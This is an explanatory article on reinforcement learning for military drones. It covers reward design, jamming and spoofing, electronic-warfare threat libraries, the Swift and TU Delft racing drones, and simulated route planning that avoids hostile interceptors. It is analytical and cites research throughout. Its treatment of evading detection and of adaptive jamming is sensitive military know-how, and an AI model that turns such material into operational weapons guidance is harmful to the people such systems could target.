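# Reinforcement learning in military drones: navigation in contested airspace and adaptive electronic warfare

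## Reinforcement learning, drones and electronic warfare: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Armed forces and researchers propose using it for two jobs in and around military drones. The first is flying an aircraft where an opponent interferes with satellite navigation and radio links. The second is choosing a response to signals that nobody has catalogued, which is part of electronic warfare (EW), the contest to use the radio spectrum and deny its use to an opponent. A drone, or uncrewed aerial system (UAS), consists of an aircraft without a pilot on board, its control station and the links between them. Contested airspace is airspace where an opponent can jam, deceive, track or shoot at aircraft.

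Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses problems that require a series of decisions with incomplete information, where the consequences may appear only many decisions later. Navigating contested airspace and adaptive electronic warfare are both problems of this kind. The term "AI drone" covers drones that use RL, image recognition or ordinary control engineering, and these methods differ in what they learn, how they fail and where a person can intervene.

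### From reward to policy

The usual mathematical model for RL is the Markov decision process. It divides the world into an agent, which is the learning software, and an environment, which is everything else, including the air, the motors and the opponent. At each time step, the agent receives a state (such as position, speed and battery charge) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state.

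The aim, in the notation of *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all the ways a run can turn out. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent of its full value. Setting γ to 1 counts every reward in full, which is workable for tasks that end.

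Training starts from a policy that acts more or less randomly. The algorithm runs the policy many times, compares the returns, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts it by making small changes to the network's weights. It learns only from the returns, without being told which actions were right.

The designers write that score, or reward. *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (Nguyen, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that must collect data from sensors scattered across a city. Its reward has four parts: points for data collected, a penalty for coming too close to a building or a no-fly zone, a penalty for each movement that does not complete the task, and a penalty for running out of time without landing safely. The drone learns its route during training;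 the reward does not specify one. The route it learns depends on how large the designers make each part of the reward relative to the others.

### A worked example: two routes

Suppose a drone can reach its destination by two routes. The short one takes 10 steps, with a 30 percent chance of losing the aircraft, and the long one takes 25 steps, with a 5 percent chance. Arrival earns 100 points. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that γ is 1 and that any loss happens at the last step, so the penalty for every step counts whether or not the drone arrives.

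If a loss scores −100 and each step scores −1, the expected return is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 30 for the short route and 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 25 = 65 for the long one, so the drone should take the long route. If a loss instead scores 0 and each step scores −3, the expected return is 70 − 30 = 40 for the short route and 95 − 75 = 20 for the long one. The drone should then take the short route, even though the dangers are the same.

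| Score for a loss | Score per step | γ | Short route | Long route | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −1 | 1 | 30 | 65 | Long |
| 0 | −3 | 1 | 40 | 20 | Short |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 60 | 70 | Long |
| −100 | −3 | 1 | 10 | 15 | Long |
| −100 | −1 | 0.95 | 17 | 12 | Short |

The middle rows show that the two changes reverse the choice only in combination. The last row keeps the first scoring and lowers only the discount factor. That setting looks purely technical, but lowering it also reverses the preference, because arrival by the long route comes later and so counts for less.

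The scoring also determines how dangerous the short route can become before the drone should avoid it. The threshold is 12.5 percent under the first scoring and 50 percent under the second. Neither figure appears in the software. Designers set the acceptable risk through the reward, whether or not they realize it, and anything they leave out of the reward, including a human order to abort, carries no weight in the drone's decisions.

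Conventional route planners also involve judgements about risk. A*, a long-established route-finding algorithm, ranks each cell of a map by adding the length of the path so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. Nguyen and colleagues note that engineers can add terms for time, energy or safety, and the weight given to each term reflects a judgement about risk. An engineer can inspect the map, the scores and the resulting path, whereas a neural network's trade-off is hard to locate among its parameters. Nguyen and colleagues say conventional planners give efficient, interpretable solutions where the surroundings are structured and at least partly known. They consider deep RL more adaptable, but say it brings new problems of safety, explainability and reliability.

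### What the drone cannot observe

A Markov decision process assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this assumption "somewhat unrealistic" because it requires the agent to observe the full state. The assumption is plainly false for a drone in contested airspace. Without a usable signal from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, the drone may have only a camera image and motion sensors to locate itself, and two fields ten kilometres apart can look the same from above. The position of a hostile radar may also be hidden.

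Such an environment is partially observable, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as one where the agent cannot observe the full state and its current observation alone is not enough to predict the next one. The common remedy is to give the agent memory, for example with a recurrent neural network that updates a summary of earlier observations at each step. A river the drone crossed two minutes ago can then help it identify which of the two fields lies below. Memory reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, and a policy that works well in a simulation with perfect positions may rely heavily on information that a jammed drone would not have.

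### Why training happens in simulators

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and an untrained policy crashes often. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why learning on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is hard. Aggressive flight takes the aircraft close to the limits of stability, where a small deviation can cause a crash, and battery life permits only a few attempts. A simulator removes both obstacles, since simulated crashes do no damage and a computer can fly many copies of the drone at once.

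Simulation is also useful for military training because no training range can provide every radar and jammer an adversary might use. Simulated opponents can stand in for them. In self-play, for example, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

Policies trained in a simulator lose performance in the real world, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap. Even a small error in the simulator can change what the drone learns. In the two-route example, if the simulator put the short route's danger at 10 percent instead of 30, the first scoring would give that route a return of 70, and the drone would learn to take it. Developers try to narrow the gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated aircraft and its disturbances from run to run so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. This helps within that range, but Ren and colleagues warn that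 performance can fall sharply outside it. Engineers can estimate a sensible range for a drone's aerodynamics, but they have to guess at one for the behaviour of an emitter that nobody has yet recorded.

### Frozen policies and policies that learn in use

Most developers freeze the policy after training, so its weights no longer change once the system is in use. The alternative is a policy that keeps learning in use, with its weights changing as new data arrive. A frozen recurrent network can still respond differently as its memory fills, but the rule that produces its responses remains the one its developers tested.

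Ren and colleagues built a counter-example at the University of Zurich, a quadrotor that keeps learning in flight. It begins with a cautious policy from a simple simulation. As it flies, the software compares predicted and measured motion and trains a small network to correct the simulator. The software then trains the policy further in the corrected simulator, starting each run from the aircraft's latest real position. A separate mechanism speeds up the planned trajectory as far as safety constraints allow. Peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second within about 100 seconds of flight. On an inspection task in strong wind, two minutes of this training cut the completion time by 42 percent.

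That is strong evidence that a particular kind of learning in flight can work. Much of the practice still took place in simulation, with real flights used to correct the model, and a conventional controller carried out the policy's commands within fixed limits. Unlike wind, an opponent who knows that a system learns from the data it receives can deliberately feed it misleading data.

### Which part of the drone learns

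According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, most drones still need an operator to fly them, navigate, identify targets and attack. A slightly different division of the work is useful for RL: stabilising the aircraft, navigating, choosing tactics, and selecting and engaging targets.

**Stabilising the aircraft** is mostly done with conventional control. The standard tool is the PID controller, a fixed formula that corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy sets how much thrust a palm-sized quadrotor should produce and how fast it should turn, and PID controllers on board carry out these commands. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy sensor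 readings, estimates the aircraft's motion. The policy runs on a computer off the aircraft and transmits its commands, which is convenient in a laboratory but vulnerable to jamming.

RL can also stabilise the aircraft. *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) reverses the roles, with ordinary autopilot firmware issuing the higher-level commands and a learned policy keeping the aircraft level. The policy runs about 400 times a second on the flight controller's own processor. The experimenters switched off the rotors in mid-air, let the quadcopter fall for one to three seconds and handed control to the policy, which recovered in all 13 trials. Knowing that a drone uses RL is therefore not enough to tell which decisions it has learned to make, since a learned stabiliser does not choose a destination or a target.

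Navigation requires working out where the aircraft is and which way it should go. Filters and satellite receivers usually handle the first task, sometimes with help from image matching. Conventional planners such as A* can handle the second, and much of the published RL work on drones offers an alternative to them. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) notes that these RL methods typically output waypoints or desired speeds and rely on simplified flight dynamics. A good route in simulation is therefore evidence of good planning but only weak evidence that a real aircraft could fly it. Some designs use several layers of control. In the simulated quadcopters of *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026), one learned policy sets target positions, a second turns them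 into thrust and tilt, and a PID controller drives the motors.

**Choosing tactics** means deciding when to turn towards an opponent, change altitude or frequency, or abandon the mission and return. Engineers can write rules for these decisions, but the case for RL is perhaps strongest here, because the value of a move depends on how an opponent reacts several moves later, which makes good rules hard to write by hand.

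**Selecting and engaging targets**, if automated at all, relies mainly on supervised image recognition, in which a network learns to reproduce the labels people have given to thousands of pictures. Unlike RL, this involves no sequence of actions and no reward accumulating over time, and the typical failure is a wrong label rather than a badly chosen risk. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that these networks need continuous updates from the field as adversaries get better at evading them. Terminal guidance, which automatically steers a drone towards an already chosen target in the last part of its flight, combines such a network with a steering routine and does not require RL either.

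Most of the machine learning in frontline drones belongs to this family. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, lists tasks such as image recognition, homing and target locking, and says an operator is still needed to identify a target or to retrain the model for new conditions. CSIS finds that no one has fielded a drone that performs the whole chain by itself, although Russia has come closest. An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. Whether a drone counts as one depends on legal definitions, not on its learning method.

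### Jamming, spoofing and the three branches of electronic warfare

A typical drone relies on radio signals for satellite navigation, its operator's commands and the video it sends back. Jamming drowns out a signal with interference. A Ukrainian officer in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* compares this to drowning out a song with something louder, or with a second rapper at the same speed so that the listener cannot tell the two voices apart. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A false satellite signal gives the receiver a wrong position. Spoofing can also imitate the operator, and the officer says his unit has sent drones false commands this way.

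Jamming and spoofing pose different problems for a learned policy. Jamming removes some of the policy's observations, and the policy can learn to fly on those that remain. Spoofing supplies plausible but false observations, which the drone has to detect by comparing sources. For example, the satellite position may shift by two kilometres when the motion sensors have recorded no such movement.

Military doctrine divides electronic warfare into three branches. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, defines electronic attack as degrading or denying an enemy's use of the spectrum, and electronic protection as preserving access for one's own side. It defines electronic support as identifying and cataloguing friendly and hostile emissions, which informs the other two branches. The branches overlap in practice, since jamming a radar is an attack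 that also protects the aircraft flying past it. Keeping a drone on course without satellite signals is a protection problem, and choosing how to jam an unfamiliar radio is an attack problem. Identifying the radio is a support problem, and largely a classification task, for which RL has no special advantage.

### The threat library and its limits

Most electronic-warfare equipment works from a threat library, a stored list of known emitters with a prepared response to each. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes the method as a memory game. A receiver scans the radio bands for bursts of energy, measures features such as average frequency, pulse length and pulse repetition rate, and compares the measurements with the library. A clear match identifies the emitter. Signals with a partial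 match or none go to analysts for later study.

This worked well while hardware largely fixed what a radar could transmit. Modern radars can change their signals through software, faster than specialists can update the library. The specialists must detect a change, determine its impact, reprogram the equipment and field the result, which takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Vedula and colleagues conclude that the most advanced threats require a response within seconds to minutes. The library also cannot describe a threat, or a response, that falls outside the model its designers built. The war in Ukraine has produced a similar problem. The officer who made the musical comparison told The Kyiv Independent that his unit can lose its ability to bring down a type of drone overnight, after the other side changes the programming or the hardware.

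There are two ways to go beyond fixed lookup. Adaptive electronic warfare adds a decision tree that recognises partial matches and allows for variations that engineers foresaw, such as a damaged antenna. Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to characterise unknown signals and choose responses. Vedula and colleagues call a system cognitive only if it can retrain or learn during use. This is a demanding test, and others use the term more loosely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) applies it to a $6.4 million US Air Force contract for algorithms that extract features from radar signals and group millions of pulses. This work is pattern recognition, and the contract's description mentions neither a reward nor a learned choice of response. The magazine also reports that some cognitive tools have reached testing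 and evaluation, but that none is yet in full operational use.

RL applies when the system must decide what to transmit and can observe, at least roughly, whether the transmission worked. Vedula and colleagues stress that cognitive systems still need training data from such libraries and perform far better with good prior intelligence. They quote an industry assessment that describes useful signal recordings as typically poor in quality, unlabelled and late, so that developers must fall back on simulation, which involves guesswork about unknown emitters.

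A system that keeps learning in use would respond to new signals sooner, but it would also disrupt the way armed forces approve equipment. Identical systems on different aircraft could learn from different signals and then classify the same emitter differently, one as a threat and another as harmless. Vedula and colleagues expect aircraft in formation to share data and any differences to concern fine distinctions, but they accept that existing validation methods are not ready for a system that changes after it is tested. Tests can also mislead because, without care, a system that learns on a test range will learn to recognise the range from accidental quirks in the equipment that imitates the enemy.

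## Drone racing: a learned controller moves from simulator to real flight

Drone racing provides the best-measured public evidence that a reinforcement-learning policy can fly a real drone at its physical limits, because it has a fixed course, a clock and human opponents. In first-person-view (FPV) racing, pilots steer quadrotors through a series of gates using goggles that show video from an onboard camera. For years, autonomous drones were far slower than human pilots. According to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, the winner of a 2016 competition got through 10 of 26 gates in 1 minute 26 seconds. In 2019 the best autonomous drone, from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), took 11 seconds to fly a course that a professional pilot flew in 6.

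*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the drone that closed this gap. Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich that appears in the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

### From camera image to command

Swift combines a perception system, which estimates where the drone is, with a policy, which controls how it flies. Only the policy is trained with RL.

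The perception system uses a camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Software tracks how features in the image move between frames, combines this with the inertial data and estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation 100 times a second. This method, called visual-inertial odometry, adds up small movements, so its errors accumulate, and motion blur at racing speed makes them worse. A neural network detects the corners of the gates in the camera image. Swift stores a map of the track, so it can calculate its position from a view of a gate. A Kalman filter uses these positions to correct the accumulated errors.

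The policy is a small network with two layers of 128 nodes. It takes 31 numbers as input: fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the four corners of the next gate, and four repeat the previous action. It outputs a total thrust and a rate of turn about each of three axes, the same four commands that human pilots send. In both cases, a conventional PID controller on board converts these into motor commands.

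### The reward and the training

Kaufmann and colleagues score each time step with this reward:

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2\, e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r^{\text{cmd}}_t - r^{\text{crash}}_t$$

Here d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, and δ is the angle between the camera's axis and that centre. The term r^cmd favours smooth commands, and r^crash is a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or the ground, either of which also ends the run. The λ values set the weight of each part.

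Over a run, the first term adds up to the distance gained towards successive gates. A detour therefore adds no reward, while a faster drone collects more because it gains more distance in a run of fixed duration. The second term rewards the drone for keeping the next gate in view, which improves the position estimate. The formula has no term for an opponent, and none of the policy's 31 inputs describes one.

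The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the policy network alongside a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. The drone does not need the critic in flight, so the critic can use the simulator's exact positions, which a real drone would not have. One hundred simulated drones flew in parallel, and each run started at a random gate. Training took 100 million steps, which ran in 50 minutes on one workstation. At Swift's rate of 100 decisions a second, that many steps would take about eleven and a half days of flight.

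### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

The simulator modelled the drone's aerodynamics using flight measurements, along with its falling battery voltage and the quirks of its PID controller. A simulation-to-reality gap remained, mainly because the real drone did not move exactly as predicted and its estimate of its own position was noisy.

To measure both errors, the team flew the simulator-trained policy around the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone precisely from outside, gave the policy the drone's position. The team compared these measurements with estimates from the onboard sensors during the same runs.

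The position errors looked largely random, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible sequences of errors instead of a single average. The errors in the predicted motion were mostly repeatable, so the software estimated them from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. The team added both error models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. Swift then raced on its onboard sensors alone. One round of measurement and training captured most of the method's benefit, since a second round changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

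Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained under idealised conditions, one trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed optimal path. Under ideal conditions, all four finished, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, only Swift completed a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because only Swift had learned from real flight data. When they gave the alternatives the same model of position errors, all three improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

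This is good evidence that correcting a simulator with real data works, but weaker evidence that RL is better than conventional control. The noise in the tests came from the same error model that Swift had trained on, so the races were a more independent test.

### Twenty-five races against three champions

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Alex Vanover had won the 2019 Drone Racing League world championship, Thomas Bitmatta had won the MultiGP International Open World Cup twice, and Marvin Schaepper had been Swiss champion three times. The three pilots had a week to practise on the track, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion.

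| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses | Opponent's best time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 | 17.956 |
| Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 | 18.746 |
| Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 | 21.160 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 | – |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. Its 15 wins in 25 races support the claim that it raced at the level of the champions, but not that it was reliably better, since a fair coin would give 15 or more heads in 25 tosses about one time in five. The evidence on speed is stronger. Over hundreds of practice and race laps, Swift had a lower average lap time than any of the pilots, and its lap times varied less, although the pilots chose when to fly fast and when to fly safely.

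Swift lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent, which it could not detect, and two because it was slower. A human with a clear lead can slow down, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, potentially taking too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

Swift also reacted faster, taking about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. It could use inertial data, which pilots on the ground lack. The pilots' cameras, however, refreshed four times as often as Swift's. The pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. They could cope with changes in lighting, while Swift's perception system could fail if the track looked different from its training data.

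### Abu Dhabi, 2025: no motion capture

Swift's developers had used motion capture on the race track to prepare it. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) ran a competition that prohibited external tracking, including motion capture, and precise measurement of the course. The organisers supplied the drones and chose the hall and track. Each drone navigated with one camera and an IMU.

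*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the TU Delft system that won the main time trial. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 28.23 metres per second, or just over 100 kilometres per hour. In Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, team member Christophe De Wagter says the team wanted to see how much intelligence they could extract from very limited resources.

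The TU Delft policy commands all four motors directly, 500 times a second, whereas Swift's policy outputs thrust and turn rates, which a PID controller converts into motor commands. The TU Delft network has three layers of 64 neurons each and is small enough to run on the flight controller's own processor. Bahnam and colleagues argue that direct motor control permits faster flight because a conventional inner controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits. Direct control also allowed an early policy to switch almost exclusively between minimum and maximum motor commands, which overheated the motors, so the team added a penalty for large changes.

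The position estimate again came from gates and inertial data. Vibration and hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which led to several crashes. The team then compared each measurement with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and used the prediction when the two differed too much. The policy that won the time trial succeeded in two out of four flights without this correction and three out of three with it. There were too few flights to give a reliable success rate, but the cause of the crashes is clear from the flight logs.

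The camera cable also picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images across ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted. With 75 percent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate before hitting the next.

In a separate knockout tournament between autonomous drones and human pilots, the TU Delft drone beat three former world champions in a row, but none of these heats was a close race between two finishers. According to the organisers' results, the drone finished the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds while its opponents recorded no finishing time, and neither side recorded one in the final. The drone was clearly fast enough to win. Killian and Yuki, the champions it met in the semi-final and final, took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in their other heats, although some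 of those were against drones that failed to finish, so the pilots may have had no reason to hurry.

### Randomising the simulator or measuring its errors

The TU Delft team had no motion capture, so it could not measure errors as Swift's developers had and relied on domain randomisation instead. It estimated the drone's physical properties from high-speed flight data, then varied them at the start of every simulated run. For most of its policies, it varied most properties by 40 or 50 percent.

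Real flights still helped to calibrate the camera. A crash or repair could shift its angle on the flexible mount, which would bias every position estimate. To correct for this, the team flew a slower, safer policy around the track and compared where the gates should have appeared in the images with where they did. An optimisation routine then adjusted the assumed camera angles to minimise the difference. In simulated tests, this brought the average error in each angle below one degree.

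Domain randomisation failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated comparison, but the TU Delft team won in Abu Dhabi with it. These results do not show whether randomisation is better than modelling the remaining error, because the TU Delft team started from measured values and used a different system for handling sensor errors. The choice depends partly on the available data, since modelling the remaining error requires accurate measurements from the place where the drone will fly and randomisation does not.

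Randomising over a wide range tends to produce slower policies, though. The TU Delft team trained several policies with different rewards and randomisation ranges, and the faster ones were generally less robust. The most reliable succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds. The fastest, at 16.56 seconds, was trained with a narrower range for some properties. During its record run, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 percent, but it stayed stable. Bahnam and colleagues take this as evidence that it could operate beyond its nominal design limits. For most properties, however, its training had covered differences of 45 percent or more, so the run provides little evidence about conditions outside the training range.

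Average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly. Some of the crashes came from vision-system errors that the simulator did not model accurately. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* quotes team member Guido de Croon as saying that training used a simplified physics simulator with no simulated vision.

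### The 2026 races

The next A2RL championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, flown by TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. TU Delft's best lap was 12.832 seconds. These times are for single laps, so they are not comparable with the 2025 figure for two laps.

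The human won the final this time. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim and TII Racing's drone had won four runs each when the drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. In the early runs, Kim had often let the drone lead and flown cleanly behind it, which worked when it began to crash. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, credited Kim's ability to recover. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby aircraft can disturb its sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues had identified largely the same weaknesses in Swift.

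Neither report describes TII Racing's controller. *On Your Own* (2025), from the same institute, credits deep RL for control with making autonomous drones able to beat champions, but this does not establish which controller the team used in January. The final is therefore only indirect evidence about RL, though it is firm evidence about autonomous racing.

Other aircraft on the course remain a problem. In the four-drone race of 2025, TU Delft's drone could not detect other drones, so it flew into a rival and came third. TU Delft won the multi-drone title in 2026, but in one four-drone race that Khaleej Times describes, two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

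### What a race course leaves out

Bug's *Anduril postavio izazov* reports that the US defence firm Anduril planned an autonomous drone race for 2026, with a November final in Ohio and prizes including possible jobs at the company. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such speeds suggest offensive and defensive military uses, though they hope the main applications will be civilian. Kaufmann and colleagues withheld Swift's full source code to guard against misuse. Racing still omits much of what makes contested airspace difficult.

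Both teams trained their policies on the course they were going to race. Bahnam and colleagues describe using a map of the gates to estimate the TU Delft drone's position, although Live Science reports that it flew without a preloaded map. The drone's vision system also depends on the gates' rectangular shape. Neither policy had to choose a destination, search for a route or decide whether to turn back.

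Nobody tries to jam or deceive the drones in a race. They do not need satellite navigation or a pilot's radio link, so jamming either would not stop them directly. They can fly without these because they pass a gate of known size and position every few metres and use it to correct their drift. A drone crossing kilometres of unmarked country has no such landmarks, and the published work on navigation under interference has to deal with that problem. In Abu Dhabi, a badly placed cable corrupted the images, and filters could reject many of the resulting errors because they did not match the expected gates. An opponent could choose false signals that match what the drone expects, which would make them harder to filter out.

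A crash in a race also does little harm, because the team can repair the drone or use another. The most reliable TU Delft policy failed in five of 43 flights, mostly because of development or hardware problems. That record is respectable for a racing team, but it doesn't show that a drone is reliable enough to fly near people or with a weapon on board. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 ends in failure, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive flights without a failure, under the conditions in which the drone will be used.

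## Finding a route under jamming and false satellite signals: the published simulations

A drone in contested airspace, unlike a racing drone, has to choose its own route. Several research groups have trained RL policies to do this and tested them almost entirely in simulation. Each study tends to model one part of the problem: hostile aircraft, poor satellite reception or false positions.

### Turning threats and lost signals into a reward

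Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, give a typical formulation. A reconnaissance drone must cross a simulated area of 10 by 10 kilometres and reach a target zone while five hostile drones patrol and try to intercept it. At each step the policy receives the drone's position and velocity, the destination, and the position, velocity and distance of a hostile drone. It can change speed and turn, at a fixed altitude. In slightly simplified notation, the reward is:

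$$r_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + C_{\text{arrive}} - C_{\text{detect}} - C_{\text{exit}} - C_{\text{fail}}$$

Here d is the distance to the target, so the first term rewards progress toward it, much as Swift's reward did. The drone gains C_arrive for entering the target zone. It loses C_detect for every step inside an opponent's detection range, C_exit for leaving the area and C_fail for staying under threat too long.

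These constants set the acceptable risk, as the score for a loss did in the two-route example. The detection penalty is also the same everywhere within an opponent's range, so moving away brings the drone no immediate credit until it is out of range.

The scenario favours the drone, which flies at 25 metres per second against the opponents' 15 and can sense them from 2 kilometres, while they can detect it only from 1.5 kilometres. The formulation has no term for jamming and calculates the drone's position directly from the equations of motion.

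*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Path Planning Under Complicated Constraints* (2025), from Cranfield University and the British company Spirent Communications, includes satellite reception in the reward. The measure is dilution of precision, which is how much the arrangement of the visible satellites magnifies ranging errors into position errors. Tall buildings raise it by hiding part of the sky. The planner earns points when the dilution falls and loses points when it rises, and a value above a set threshold ends the run with a penalty. Other terms in the reward cover progress, arrival, collisions, no-fly zones, altitude, time and the boundary of the area.

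The planner therefore treats a place with bad reception as something to avoid, like a no-fly zone. The simulator still gives the policy the drone's exact position, even there. The researchers added position errors only after the path was finished, so the policy never had to fly using a wrong position. The planner also relies on a forecast of reception in the city, which would not include an enemy jammer.

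### REINFORCE and PPO

The reception-aware planner uses PPO, the algorithm that trained Swift. REINFORCE is older and simpler and still serves as a yardstick; Sujecki and Frąszczak compared the two in the journal *Sensors* in 2026. Both algorithms adjust the policy's weights, θ, in the direction that should raise the expected return. REINFORCE waits until a run ends and then makes this change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

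G_t is the total reward from step t to the end of the run, and α scales the change to the weights. The gradient term is the direction that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. If G_t is negative, the update makes that action less likely.

REINFORCE is simple but noisy. Under the first scoring in the two-route example, the long route returns 75 points when the drone arrives and −125 when it is lost, and the short route returns 90 or −110. The long route averages 65 points and the short route 30. Yet a single successful flight on the short route strengthens that choice more than a successful flight on the long one, and a single loss on the long route weakens the better choice. REINFORCE needs many runs before the averages outweigh these chance results, and in its basic form it uses each run only once.

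PPO reduces the noise with its critic, judging an action by its advantage, Â, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. PPO also limits how far one round of training can push the policy, by maximising this quantity:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The ratio ρ_t is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and ε is often set to 0.2. With that setting, if the old policy chose an action 10 percent of the time, there is no further gain in that round from raising its probability above 12 percent if it turned out well, or from lowering it below 8 percent if it turned out badly. This limit makes it safer to train several times on the same batch of flights, which helps when simulation is slow. Neither algorithm can make up for information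 missing from the simulator.

### What the route planners achieved

Fu and Yang use a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each available action and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. Their system has three such networks, for cruising, keeping clear of opponents and breaking away after detection. A separate recurrent network predicts where a hostile drone will be at the next step. Fu and Yang report 50 test runs of each method after 40,000 training episodes.

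| Method | Successful missions | Average exposures per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimisation | 69% | 1.87 |
| Game theory | 77% | 1.41 |
| One Q-learning network | 64% | 1.56 |
| Three networks, no prediction | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three networks with prediction | 88% | 0.24 |

Neither particle swarm optimisation nor the game-theory method involves learning. The first repeatedly improves a set of candidate routes, and the second picks moves on the assumption that the opponent is rational.

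The figures of 69 and 77 percent for these two methods do not fit the stated fifty runs, which can only give even percentages. They must come from a different number of runs or from a reporting error. Fu and Yang also describe exposure as a count in one place and a time in seconds in another.

The full system succeeded in 44 of 50 missions and the single network in 32, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without prediction, the system succeeded in 40, and the difference between 40 and 44 could easily be due to chance. Exposures were much lower with prediction, at 0.24 per mission compared with 1.15 without it.

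Fu and Yang attribute the system's lead over the non-learning methods mainly to prediction. But the prediction network is trained on recorded movements by supervised learning, not RL, and a conventional planner could use its forecasts just as well. A comparison that gave every method the same forecasts would show what RL contributes.

Another weakness is the rule for switching between the three networks, which gives control to whichever has the highest advantage for an action. In the formula Fu and Yang use to train the networks, adding the same constant to all of one network's advantages leaves its estimated returns unchanged, yet that constant could give it control. Each network also learns from a different reward, so their advantages have no common scale. The switching worked as intended during training, with the cruising network in control most often and the breakaway network least, but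 the formula does not guarantee this.

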